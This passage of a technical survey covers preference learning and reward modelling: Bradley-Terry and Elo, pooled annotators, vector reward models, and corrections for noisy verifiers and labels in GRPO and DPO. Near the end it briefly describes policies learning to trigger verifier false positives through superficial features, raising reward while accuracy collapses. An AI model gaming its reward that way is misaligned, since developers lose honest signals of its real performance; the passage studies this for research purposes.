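*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry fits the data for a prompt if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies $P(y,y')/P(y',y)=h(y)/h(y')$ for every pair in the data. Here $P(y,y')$ is how often the data contain $y$ as the chosen response and $y'$ as the rejected one.

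Developers can satisfy this condition by design. Suppose they draw every chosen response from a strong model, which produces response $y$ with probability $g(y)$, and every rejected one from a weak model, which produces it with probability $b(y)$. Then $h=g/b$ and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, but the reward it recovers is $\log(g/b)$. This reward measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a response, which may not match what people prefer.

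### Elo ratings on eight datasets

Chess organisations and many online games rate players with the Elo system, which keeps one number $\theta$ per player. Before a game it predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $p=\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. Afterwards it adds $\eta(o-p)$ to $i$'s rating and subtracts the same amount from $j$'s, where $o$ is 1 for a win by $i$ and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is a step size. The usual justification is that these updates gradually estimate a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores.

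Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested that justification on eight datasets. They split each dataset's games randomly into two halves and estimated ratings from the first. On the second half, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model with and without two extra predictors, the two players' ratings from the first half. If Bradley-Terry is true, the extra predictors can only fit noise, and twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution. On six datasets, the gains were far too large for that, so the test rejected Bradley-Terry. On the other two, Hearthstone and LLM Arena, these predictors did not improve the fit significantly, but the test rejected Bradley-Terry with another pair of predictors suited to cyclic patterns.

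With this much data, a test can reject the model even when the departure from it is small. The tennis statistic of 37.3 is overwhelming evidence against the model, but the log-likelihood improves by only about 0.0002 per game. For Go, the improvement is 0.015 per game. These figures cover only the departures that the extra predictors can detect, so the true misfit may be larger.

Tang and colleagues then compared Elo with two richer systems. Elo2k gives each player two four-number vectors, $u$ and $v$, and predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\sigma(u_i\cdot v_j-u_j\cdot v_i)$, which allows cycles. Pairwise keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players, starting as if each had already won five games against the other. Each system predicted every game using only earlier games. The table gives each system's average cross-entropy. Lower is better, and guessing scores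 0.693.

| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju (a board game) | 5,013 | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 426,105 | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 184,920 | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
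| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| LLM Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo clearly beat both richer systems on StarCraft, renju, tennis and Scrabble. On Go, it lost to Elo2k, but TrueSkill did better than either, at 0.632. Like Elo, TrueSkill ranks players by one number, but it also tracks how uncertain that number is. Hearthstone, a card game in which the "players" are 27 types of deck, was the only game where the richer systems beat every single-score method.

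Pairwise did badly on tennis because 7,245 players form 26 million possible pairs, and the dataset has only 190,230 games. Most pairs had never met, so the prediction was usually 0.5. Hearthstone has 351 pairs and an average of 178 games for each.

### Misspecification error and regret

To explain these results, Tang and colleagues stop treating Elo as an estimate of true scores. The cross-entropy for a game is a convex function of the ratings, and its gradient is $-(o-p)$ for player $i$ and $+(o-p)$ for player $j$. The Elo update is therefore one step of gradient descent on the latest game. After $T$ games, its total loss splits exactly into two parts:

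$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_t)=\min_\theta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta)\;+\;\text{regret}.$$

The minimum is the loss of the best fixed ratings chosen with hindsight. Tang and colleagues call it the misspecification error, although it also includes the unavoidable randomness of the games. Regret is the extra loss from learning the ratings along the way. A richer model lowers the minimum but usually has more regret, which resembles the tradeoff between bias and variance in the earlier crossing-point calculation.

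A standard theorem bounds the regret of gradient descent on convex losses, whatever process produced the data. For $N$ players whose ratings stay between −5 and 5, it gives

$$\frac{\text{regret}}{T}\le 21\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}.$$

The bound doesn't require Bradley-Terry to be true or players' skills to stay constant. It falls as the number of games per player rises, which is why sparse data are a problem. But it is much too loose to explain the actual losses. For tennis it is about 4.1, while predicting 50% for every game gives a loss of only 0.69. It also doesn't prove that Elo2k must have more regret, because Elo2k's loss isn't convex and no comparable theorem covers it.

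The experiments support the explanation better. Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 games from win-rate tables that had a consistent ranking but violated Bradley-Terry. With 1,000 players, or 200 games each, Elo predicted well and the richer systems had high regret. With 100 players, or 2,000 games each, Elo and Elo2k had small regret, and the richer systems could outperform Elo where they fitted the table better. In another test with 1,000 players, strengths drifted and players met only opponents of similar rank. Elo still did reasonably well, but Elo2k became much worse.

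The evidence from real games is less clear. Elo2k had a lower loss than Elo among 480 very active Go players with about 2,150 games each, but it also had a lower loss on the full Go data. Selecting active players also changes who is playing, not just how much they play. A cleaner test of sparsity used one table of win rates for AlphaStar, a set of StarCraft-playing programs, to generate two datasets, one ten times larger than the other. The rating systems' relative performance still depended mainly on the number of games.

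The richer model may not win even with plenty of data. LLM Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, has the most games per player of the eight datasets but shows no benefit from Elo2k. The best Elo2k fit in hindsight is hardly better than the best Elo fit on this dataset, so the extra flexibility can't help much.

### Ratings that reverse the true order

Good predictions don't guarantee a correct ranking. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, where 1 is the strongest and 5 the weakest. Player 2 beats player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But the schedule contains only four pairings:

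| Pairing | Winner's share of games |
|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 99% |
| 2 beats 4 | 70% |
| 4 beats 5 | 51% |
| 3 beats 5 | 99% |

The Bradley-Terry fit matches all four results exactly. It puts player 3 at 4.60 above player 5, but player 2 only 0.89 above player 5, because the link between players 2 and 5 runs through player 4. The fitted scores therefore give player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2. More games on the same schedule would only make this error look more certain. With 10,000 games, the uncertainty intervals for the ratings of players 2 and 3 are already far apart.

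If opponents are drawn uniformly at random, the ranking converges to the order of average win rates. That order is correct in this example, as it is whenever a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. In preference datasets, developers choose the pairings, for example by matching the best and worst of several responses, so a misspecified reward model can be distorted in a similar way.

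### One comparison per response

Reward modelling looks like an extreme case of sparse data. Sun and colleagues point out that when each response appears in only one comparison, $N$ responses have only $N/2$ comparisons, well below the order of $N\log N$ needed to score $N$ items separately. Separate scores could then fit any set of labels perfectly, and no cycle could appear in the data. Evidence of a cycle has to come from patterns shared by many responses.

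The Elo result doesn't apply directly to reward models. Elo2k needs more parameters for each new player, but a reward model computes every score from shared features, so its size doesn't grow with the number of responses. Replacing one output with six on top of 4,096 features adds about 20,000 weights to a model that may have 8 billion, so the increase in variance could be small. But the data often lack information about why two annotators disagreed, and a larger output can't supply it.

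### Pooled annotators and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns when something it can't observe affects the labels. They call this *hidden context*, and it includes who the annotator is and which instructions they followed. Suppose that the data are unlimited, all pairs of responses are equally common and the scores can take any values. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $c$, counting $p(a,a)$ as one half. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each score $\hat u(a)$ is zero, which gives

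$$\sum_c\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_c p(a,c).$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every response, so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average is 0.7 and the reward model ranks it first. One could defend B as the compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on C being in the dataset, since A would win without it. The majority could also make A win by pretending to rank B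 last, so annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The Borda count also does not reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users can say whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from the extra text, while the rest gain 20. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but 80% of labels oppose it, so the reward model scores a response that mentions the grant 1.39 lower than one that does not. This problem disappears under mild conditions if individual utilities have the same distribution around the average for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

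Asking the same person a question repeatedly can help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person's answers follow their own Bradley-Terry model with a known noise level. The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility gap by maximum likelihood, within the known limits, and average the estimates. This can need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repeats per person, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two items, because the limits bias the estimates and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias.

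A different formula needs only about $\log(1/\Delta)$ repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that this is the best possible rate. If a person picks A in $W$ of $d$ comparisons, the estimated gap is $H_W-H_{d-W}$ divided by the noise parameter, where $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$. For a true gap of 1, the estimate averages 0.82 with three repeats and 0.99 with ten. Repeated comparisons are hard to collect. An early LLM Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user, and people who answer the same question ten times will probably remember what they chose, so their answers won't be independent.

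### Distributions in place of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, uses ordinary anonymous comparisons but predicts a range of utilities for each response. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and its loss when annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Another version predicts probabilities for a fixed set of utility levels. Both treat the utilities of the two responses as independent, although the same annotator judged both. The impossibility result still applies, so the learned distributions depend partly on such assumptions.

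They tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The reward models were not given information about which criterion each annotator used. The jailbreak rate in the table is how often a model scored a harmful response to a manipulative prompt above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model's ranking of responses to harmless prompts matched the annotators' ranking.

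| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Utility levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Utility levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were ranked by average predicted utility, both distributional models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks. They did better only with a cautious rule that ranks responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution. Under this rule, a harmful response with a mean of 2 and a deviation of 3 scores −5.0, below a safe response with a mean of 1 and a deviation of 0.5, which scores −0.2. The richer model makes this rule possible, but helpfulness accuracy falls by about two points. The mean-and-deviation model also helped to detect the mixture of instructions. It attributed a 0.53 share of the variation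 in utility to the responses themselves on the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate parts.

### Vector scores

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models cyclic preferences by giving each response a vector. In the simplest case, the vector is a point on a circle at angle $\phi$, and the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are $\lambda\sin(\phi_i-\phi_j)$, where $\lambda$ depends on the prompt. Three responses spaced 120° apart then form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next by the same log-odds. Larger vectors combine several such circles.

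Zhang and colleagues constructed preference cycles from rated responses. The vector model reached 100% accuracy on them, and Bradley-Terry reached between 50% and 63%. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so it can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, and it was often close to that ceiling of 67%. The vector model can therefore represent cycles, but because these cycles were constructed, the test doesn't show that real preferences contain many.

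On RewardBench, the best vector model averaged 82.3 against the Bradley-Terry baseline's 74.9 with a 2-billion-parameter language model, and 91.9 against 90.6 with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench tests separate pairs, which can't form cycles, so the gain probably comes from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as the bounded scores or the scaling by prompt. The baseline may also have been weak, since Skywork-Reward scored 92.5 with the same 8-billion-parameter model and a version of the same data.

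A later test in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage for vector models over Bradley-Terry. On RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four responses, Bradley-Terry scored 70.1 at 8 billion parameters, and two vector models of the same size scored 70.1 and 69.7. Huang and colleagues also identify a weakness in the vector model. On a single circle, a response beats only those less than 180° behind it, so no response can beat all three members of a cycle. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of them, some cycles still can't have a clear winner.

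The proposed solution adds an ordinary score to the vector term, so that a good enough response can beat every other response. This hybrid scored 71.0 at 8 billion parameters. At 2 billion it scored 57.6, compared with 55.9 for Bradley-Terry and 56.4 for the better vector model. The gain at 8 billion parameters is hard to distinguish from noise, since removing parts of a larger version of the hybrid sometimes raised its score by more than half a point.

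The effect on trained policies depends on how training uses the vectors. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with two self-play methods and two sizes of reward model, then measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each policy's answers to a reference model's. After three rounds, the policies trained with the vector model had higher raw win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons, but lower win rates in all four after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. In one comparison, the vector-trained policy's answers averaged 3,249 tokens, against 1,969 for the policy trained with Bradley-Terry.

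Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got a much better result by changing the policy update. For each circle, their method averages a response's scores against the other responses in its group and normalises the results as GRPO does. It then combines the normalised results from all the circles into one advantage. A controller intervenes if a single circle starts to account for most of the variation. With three circles, the length-corrected win rate was 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same preference data.

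With one circle the method reached only 44.2%, so most of the gain depends on having several. Normalising the circles together lowered the result by about 4 points, and switching off the controller lowered it by 3.7. Cycles are unlikely to explain the gain, because three responses in a symmetric cycle would each average zero against the others and get no advantage. The gain more plausibly comes from stopping one aspect of quality, such as length, from dominating the update. Several ordinary scores, each normalised separately, might do the same, but none of the five baselines does this. Umer and colleagues compared the methods at the third epoch, after the GRPO baseline had peaked, so stopping GRPO earlier would have narrowed the gap.

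## Correcting for wrong labels and imperfect checkers

A richer preference model still learns the wrong preferences if its labels are wrong. Another family of principled objectives therefore models the errors and adjusts the reward or loss to compensate. The mathematics is simplest for a verifier, because each answer is either correct or incorrect.

### The backward correction

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the verifier gives. The false-positive rate, $fp$, is the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect answer. The false-negative rate, $fn$, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. An incorrect answer therefore earns $fp$ on average and a correct one earns $1-fn$, and one formula covers both cases:

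$$E[\tilde r\mid r^*]=fp+(1-fp-fn)\,r^*.$$

Statisticians call the factor $J=1-fp-fn$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. If $J$ is negative, incorrect answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

Solving for $r^*$ gives a reward that is right on average:

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-fp}{1-fp-fn}.$$

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) developed this method, called the backward correction, for neural network classifiers, and *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) derived it for verifier rewards. With $fp=0.1$ and $fn=0.3$, an accepted answer gets 1.5 instead of 1, and a rejected answer gets −0.17 instead of 0. A correct answer then earns $0.7\times1.5-0.3\times0.17=1$ on average, and an incorrect one earns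 $0.1\times1.5-0.9\times0.17=0$.

The correction removes the bias but adds variance. The corrected reward's variance is $fn(1-fn)/J^2$ for a correct answer and $fp(1-fp)/J^2$ for an incorrect one, or 0.58 and 0.25 in this example. If $fp$ is 0.4 and $fn$ is 0.5, $J$ falls to 0.1, the two rewards become 6 and −4, and the variances rise to 25 and 24. When $fp$ and $fn$ add up to 1, the formula divides by zero, because the verdicts contain no information about correctness.

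Real verifiers cover much of this range. The table's first two rows come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. The others come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026), which turned reward models into verifiers by accepting every response with a positive score.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
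| Rule-based checker, competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath reward model, school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama-based reward model, school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| Mistral-based reward model, programming | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

The reward-model rates may not hold during training. El Mansouri and colleagues measured them on a set of answers, half of which they had made wrong by altering numbers or adding bugs, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these errors.

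### What GRPO leaves of the correction

The backward correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, $J$. Standard GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the correction as long as $J$ is positive. For example, if a verifier accepts one response in eight, the corrected rewards are 1.5 and −0.17 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are still 2.65 and −0.38.

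In Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, or 1.67 in the example. This lengthens the training steps and weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model relative to the reward. An engineer could get the same result by changing two settings, without knowing either error rate. The correction would do more if the error rates differed between prompts, because it would then change how much weight each prompt gets. However, El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all prompts.

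To make a correction that survives in standard GRPO, they also changed the divisor. Verifier errors alter the spread of the rewards, so GRPO divides by the wrong number. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the variance that error-free rewards would have had:

$$Z=\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,fn(1-fn)+(1-\bar r)\,fp(1-fp)}{(1-fp-fn)^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average corrected reward. They then divide by $\sqrt Z$. Suppose that $fp=0.1$, $fn=0.3$ and the policy solves a problem half the time. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.667, of which the errors account for 0.417, so $Z$ is 0.25, the correct value for an even chance of success. The adjustment makes the advantages 1.63 times as large as in plain GRPO. The factor is 2.04 for a problem that the policy solves a tenth of the time and 2.67 for one that it solves nine times in ten, so the adjustment also shifts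 weight between problems.

These figures assume a large group, but the experiments used five responses per problem, which is too few for a reliable estimate. With the error rates of the Llama-based reward model, four acceptances out of five give $Z=-0.15$. A variance can't be negative, so the method substitutes a small positive number, and the size of the update then depends on that arbitrary choice.

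The table shows the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics after training with standard GRPO.

| Source of errors | No correction | Backward correction | With adjusted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial flips | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama-based reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath reward model | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that the backward correction needs the variance adjustment. But by their cancellation argument, the first two columns describe the same algorithm. The 3.7-point difference more likely reflects variation between runs, and each configuration had only one random seed. The variance adjustment helped in every case, but its gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points were all smaller than that difference.

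The correction's largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, under Dr. GRPO. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the AceMath reward model reached 52.5% without the correction and 59.2% with it. Here the correction only multiplied the advantages by 1.70, while the learning rate and drift penalty stayed the same. The improvement may well be real, since the correction also helped in all 16 comparisons with artificial flips under Dr. GRPO, by as much as 15.5 points. But the comparison doesn't show that the noise model was necessary, because a larger step size might have worked as well.

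A shorter experiment supports this explanation. GRPO usually limits how far one update can move the policy, but El Mansouri and colleagues removed that limit in their main runs. With $fp=0.1$ and $fn=0.2$, restoring the usual limit raised accuracy without the correction from 51.3% to 57.0% and reduced the correction's gain from 6.7 points to 4.0. A very tight limit, which would block longer steps, reduced the gain to 1.1 points.

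### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues also proposed a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. For classifiers, a forward correction leaves the labels alone and passes the model's predictions through the noise model before comparing them with the labels. For rewards, the same goal leads to a weight for each update. Suppose that an accepted response gets a weight of $fn$ and a rejected one gets $-(1-fn)$. The average weight of a correct answer is

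$$(1-fn)\,fn-fn\,(1-fn)=0,$$

and that of an incorrect answer is $fp\cdot fn-(1-fp)(1-fn)=-J$. Training therefore pushes incorrect answers down and, on average, leaves correct ones alone, so their share grows. The false-positive rate affects only the speed.

These weights also equal the raw reward minus $1-fn$, so subtracting the group's mean would cancel the $1-fn$ term. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward and backward corrections affect GRPO only if developers apply them after its normalisation.

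Cai and colleagues estimated the rule-based checker's false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of its rejections to a small language model. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Correcting the checker's verdicts directly gains about as much. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that more than 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. They trained a small language model to review the rejections and restore the correct answers, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per training step. This method assumes nothing about how the errors arise.

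### Wrong answer keys

A verifier that compares answers perfectly still gives wrong rewards if the answer key is wrong. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that wrong labels hardly mattered. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on labels that were supposedly all incorrect and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It came within 5 points of the same model trained on correct labels.

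In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of those labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. Other answers were equivalent to the key but in a different format. They then used a stronger language model to list every valid answer and another to check for equivalence, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

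Training on the remaining labels gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. Because the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes, it reproduced them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the proportion of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

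Zhu and Kang compared plain GRPO with five alternatives when half the labels were wrong. Four were recent algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, that change the normalisation, the sampling or the limit on updates. The fifth was the forward correction, using the true noise rates. None of the five improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct labels. Zhu and Kang did not test the backward or variance-adjusted corrections.

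Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from a dataset of questions paired with database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently improve accuracy and did significantly worse than plain GRPO on one model.

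The corrections fail here because they assume that errors occur independently at a fixed rate, whereas a wrong key affects every response to its question. Suppose that half the keys are wrong, and that 40% of the policy's wrong answers to those questions match the key. If the two halves are equally difficult, the overall rates are $fn=0.5$ and $fp=0.2$, so $J=1-fn-fp=0.3$ and the rewards look usable. But $J$ is 1 on questions with a correct key and $1-1-0.4=-0.4$ on those with a wrong key. A backward correction based on the overall rates multiplies all reward differences by $1/0.3$, so it also strengthens the reward for wrong answers that match the key. As the policy learns those answers, $J$ on the questions with wrong keys falls towards −1.

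### When errors slow learning and when they ruin it

The theory of random errors is much more optimistic. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO as a process that moves probability from bad answers to good ones. If $p$ is the probability of a bad answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, their equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad answers eventually disappear, however noisy the rewards are. At $J=0$ there is no systematic change, and if $J$ is negative, bad answers take over.

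False negatives can greatly lengthen the training needed to reach a low error rate. With perfect rewards, the error rate $p$ eventually falls as $4/(\eta t)^2$. With false negatives, it falls only as $\sqrt{fn(1-fn)}/(J\eta t)$. For $fp=0.1$ and $fn=0.3$, these formulas imply that reaching a 1% error rate takes about 4 times as long as with perfect rewards, and reaching 0.1% takes about 12 times as long. A training run of fixed length would therefore end with lower accuracy even if the theory is exactly right. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, models trained at $J=0.3$ scored 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

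*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation, which is evidence against the idea that extra computation can make up for noise. However, the experiments increased the number of responses per prompt, while the theory concerns the length of training.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise strictly lowers final accuracy when training penalizes drift from the starting model, but their formula implies that this effect is negligible at the penalty weight they used, 0.01. For $fp=0.1$, $fn=0.3$ and a problem that the starting model solves at least 1% of the time, the predicted final failure rate is below $e^{-100}$ with or without noise. The losses they measured, 0.2 to 30.7 points, must come from something the formula omits, such as limited training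 time.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the conflicting claims by distinguishing kinds of error. Lv and colleagues had found that flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Those flips were random, while Zhu and Kang's wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. The corrections have worked on random errors but failed on wrong answer keys.

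The measured damage differs less than the two conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped, about the same as Zhu and Kang found with half the keys wrong. Flips can even do more damage than wrong keys at the same rate. Flipping half the questions stopped learning altogether, because a flipped question rewards every wrong answer, while a wrong key rewards only one. In a study that used the model's most common answer as the label, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, even though only 37% of the labels were. Tolerance also varies between models, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% of questions flipped.

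Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous than either kind. Some verifiers accept a response for a superficial feature, whether or not the answer is correct. If the policy produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it, the reward rises while true accuracy stalls or collapses. The initial error rate doesn't predict this danger well, because a rare false positive becomes common once the policy learns to cause it. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean rewards. They found no test of the forward or backward correction against this kind of error. A correction based on error rates measured before training would be out of date as soon as the policy changed.

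Other departures from independence may do much less harm. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) tested noise correction on five patterns of error. Accuracy was 72.4% when false positives and false negatives were equally common, 71.6% when errors depended on confidence, and 71.3% when two verifiers made correlated mistakes. A selective method with about half the coverage scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher in every case.

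### Flipped preference labels

For preference pairs, the simplest noise model has one parameter, the probability $\epsilon$ that a label is wrong. Let $p=\sigma(d)$ be the model's predicted probability for the recorded choice, where $d$ is the score gap in its favour. The plain loss is $-\log p$. If labels are flipped at random, the recorded choice has probability $(1-\epsilon)p+\epsilon(1-p)$, and using the negative logarithm of this as the loss is a forward correction.

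Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023) uses an upper bound on that loss:

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log p-\epsilon\log(1-p).$$

This is label smoothing, which replaces a hard label of 1 with a soft label of $1-\epsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale:

$$\frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log p+\epsilon\log(1-p)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

They call the result robust DPO. To check that it is unbiased, write $L$ for the plain loss on the true label and $L'$ for the loss on its reverse. The average over flips is

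$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\epsilon)L-\epsilon L'\big]+\epsilon\big[(1-\epsilon)L'-\epsilon L\big]}{1-2\epsilon}=L.$$

Robust DPO is the backward correction with both error rates equal to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.2$, conservative DPO trains towards a label of 0.8, while robust DPO trains towards 1.33. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) proves that, in classification, the backward correction is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative rate.

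The two losses therefore move the score gap in opposite directions. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a true score gap of 1, random label flips shrink the gap in the data to 0.57. Conservative DPO shrinks it further, to 0.34, while robust DPO restores it to 1, given enough data.

The table shows how strongly one recorded pair pushes the gap upwards at $\epsilon=0.1$.

| Loss | Pull at $d=-4$ | Pull at $d=0$ | Pull at $d=4$ |
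|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Conservative | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Robust | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Forward | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Robust DPO updates the model more strongly than the plain loss on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. The errors from wrong labels cancel only on average, across many pairs that share features. On a single pair the robust loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the reward gap between the two responses grows. A network large enough to memorise its training pairs could therefore lower the loss indefinitely by widening the gap in the wrong direction on mislabelled pairs. *Label Noise* (2023) identifies a related flaw in corrected losses for classifiers. When labels are noisy, a model that fits the true pattern can reduce the loss only to a certain level, and training that lowers it further is overfitting.

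*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that memorise. When each item has only one label, a corrected loss makes the network memorise that label even if it is wrong, while label smoothing still gives some protection. Preference datasets typically have one label per pair, so this is a reason to prefer the conservative loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments favoured the robust objective. In the first, they randomly flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 pairs, then used the pairs to train a language model to write positive film reviews. They trained it both directly with DPO and through a separate reward model. The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1. The review columns give the average reward, which was 0.99 with clean labels. The dialogue columns give the percentage improvement in win rate over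 the starting model.

| Loss | Reviews, DPO | Reviews, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.88 | 0.78 | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.87 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| Robust | 0.99 | 0.94 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

The review experiment satisfies the theory's assumptions because the flips were independent and Chowdhury and colleagues knew the flip rate. The DPO run also made less than two passes through the data, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual labels. Even under these conditions, their bound implies that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as much data as plain DPO with clean labels, or 1.6 times at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 25 times at 0.4.

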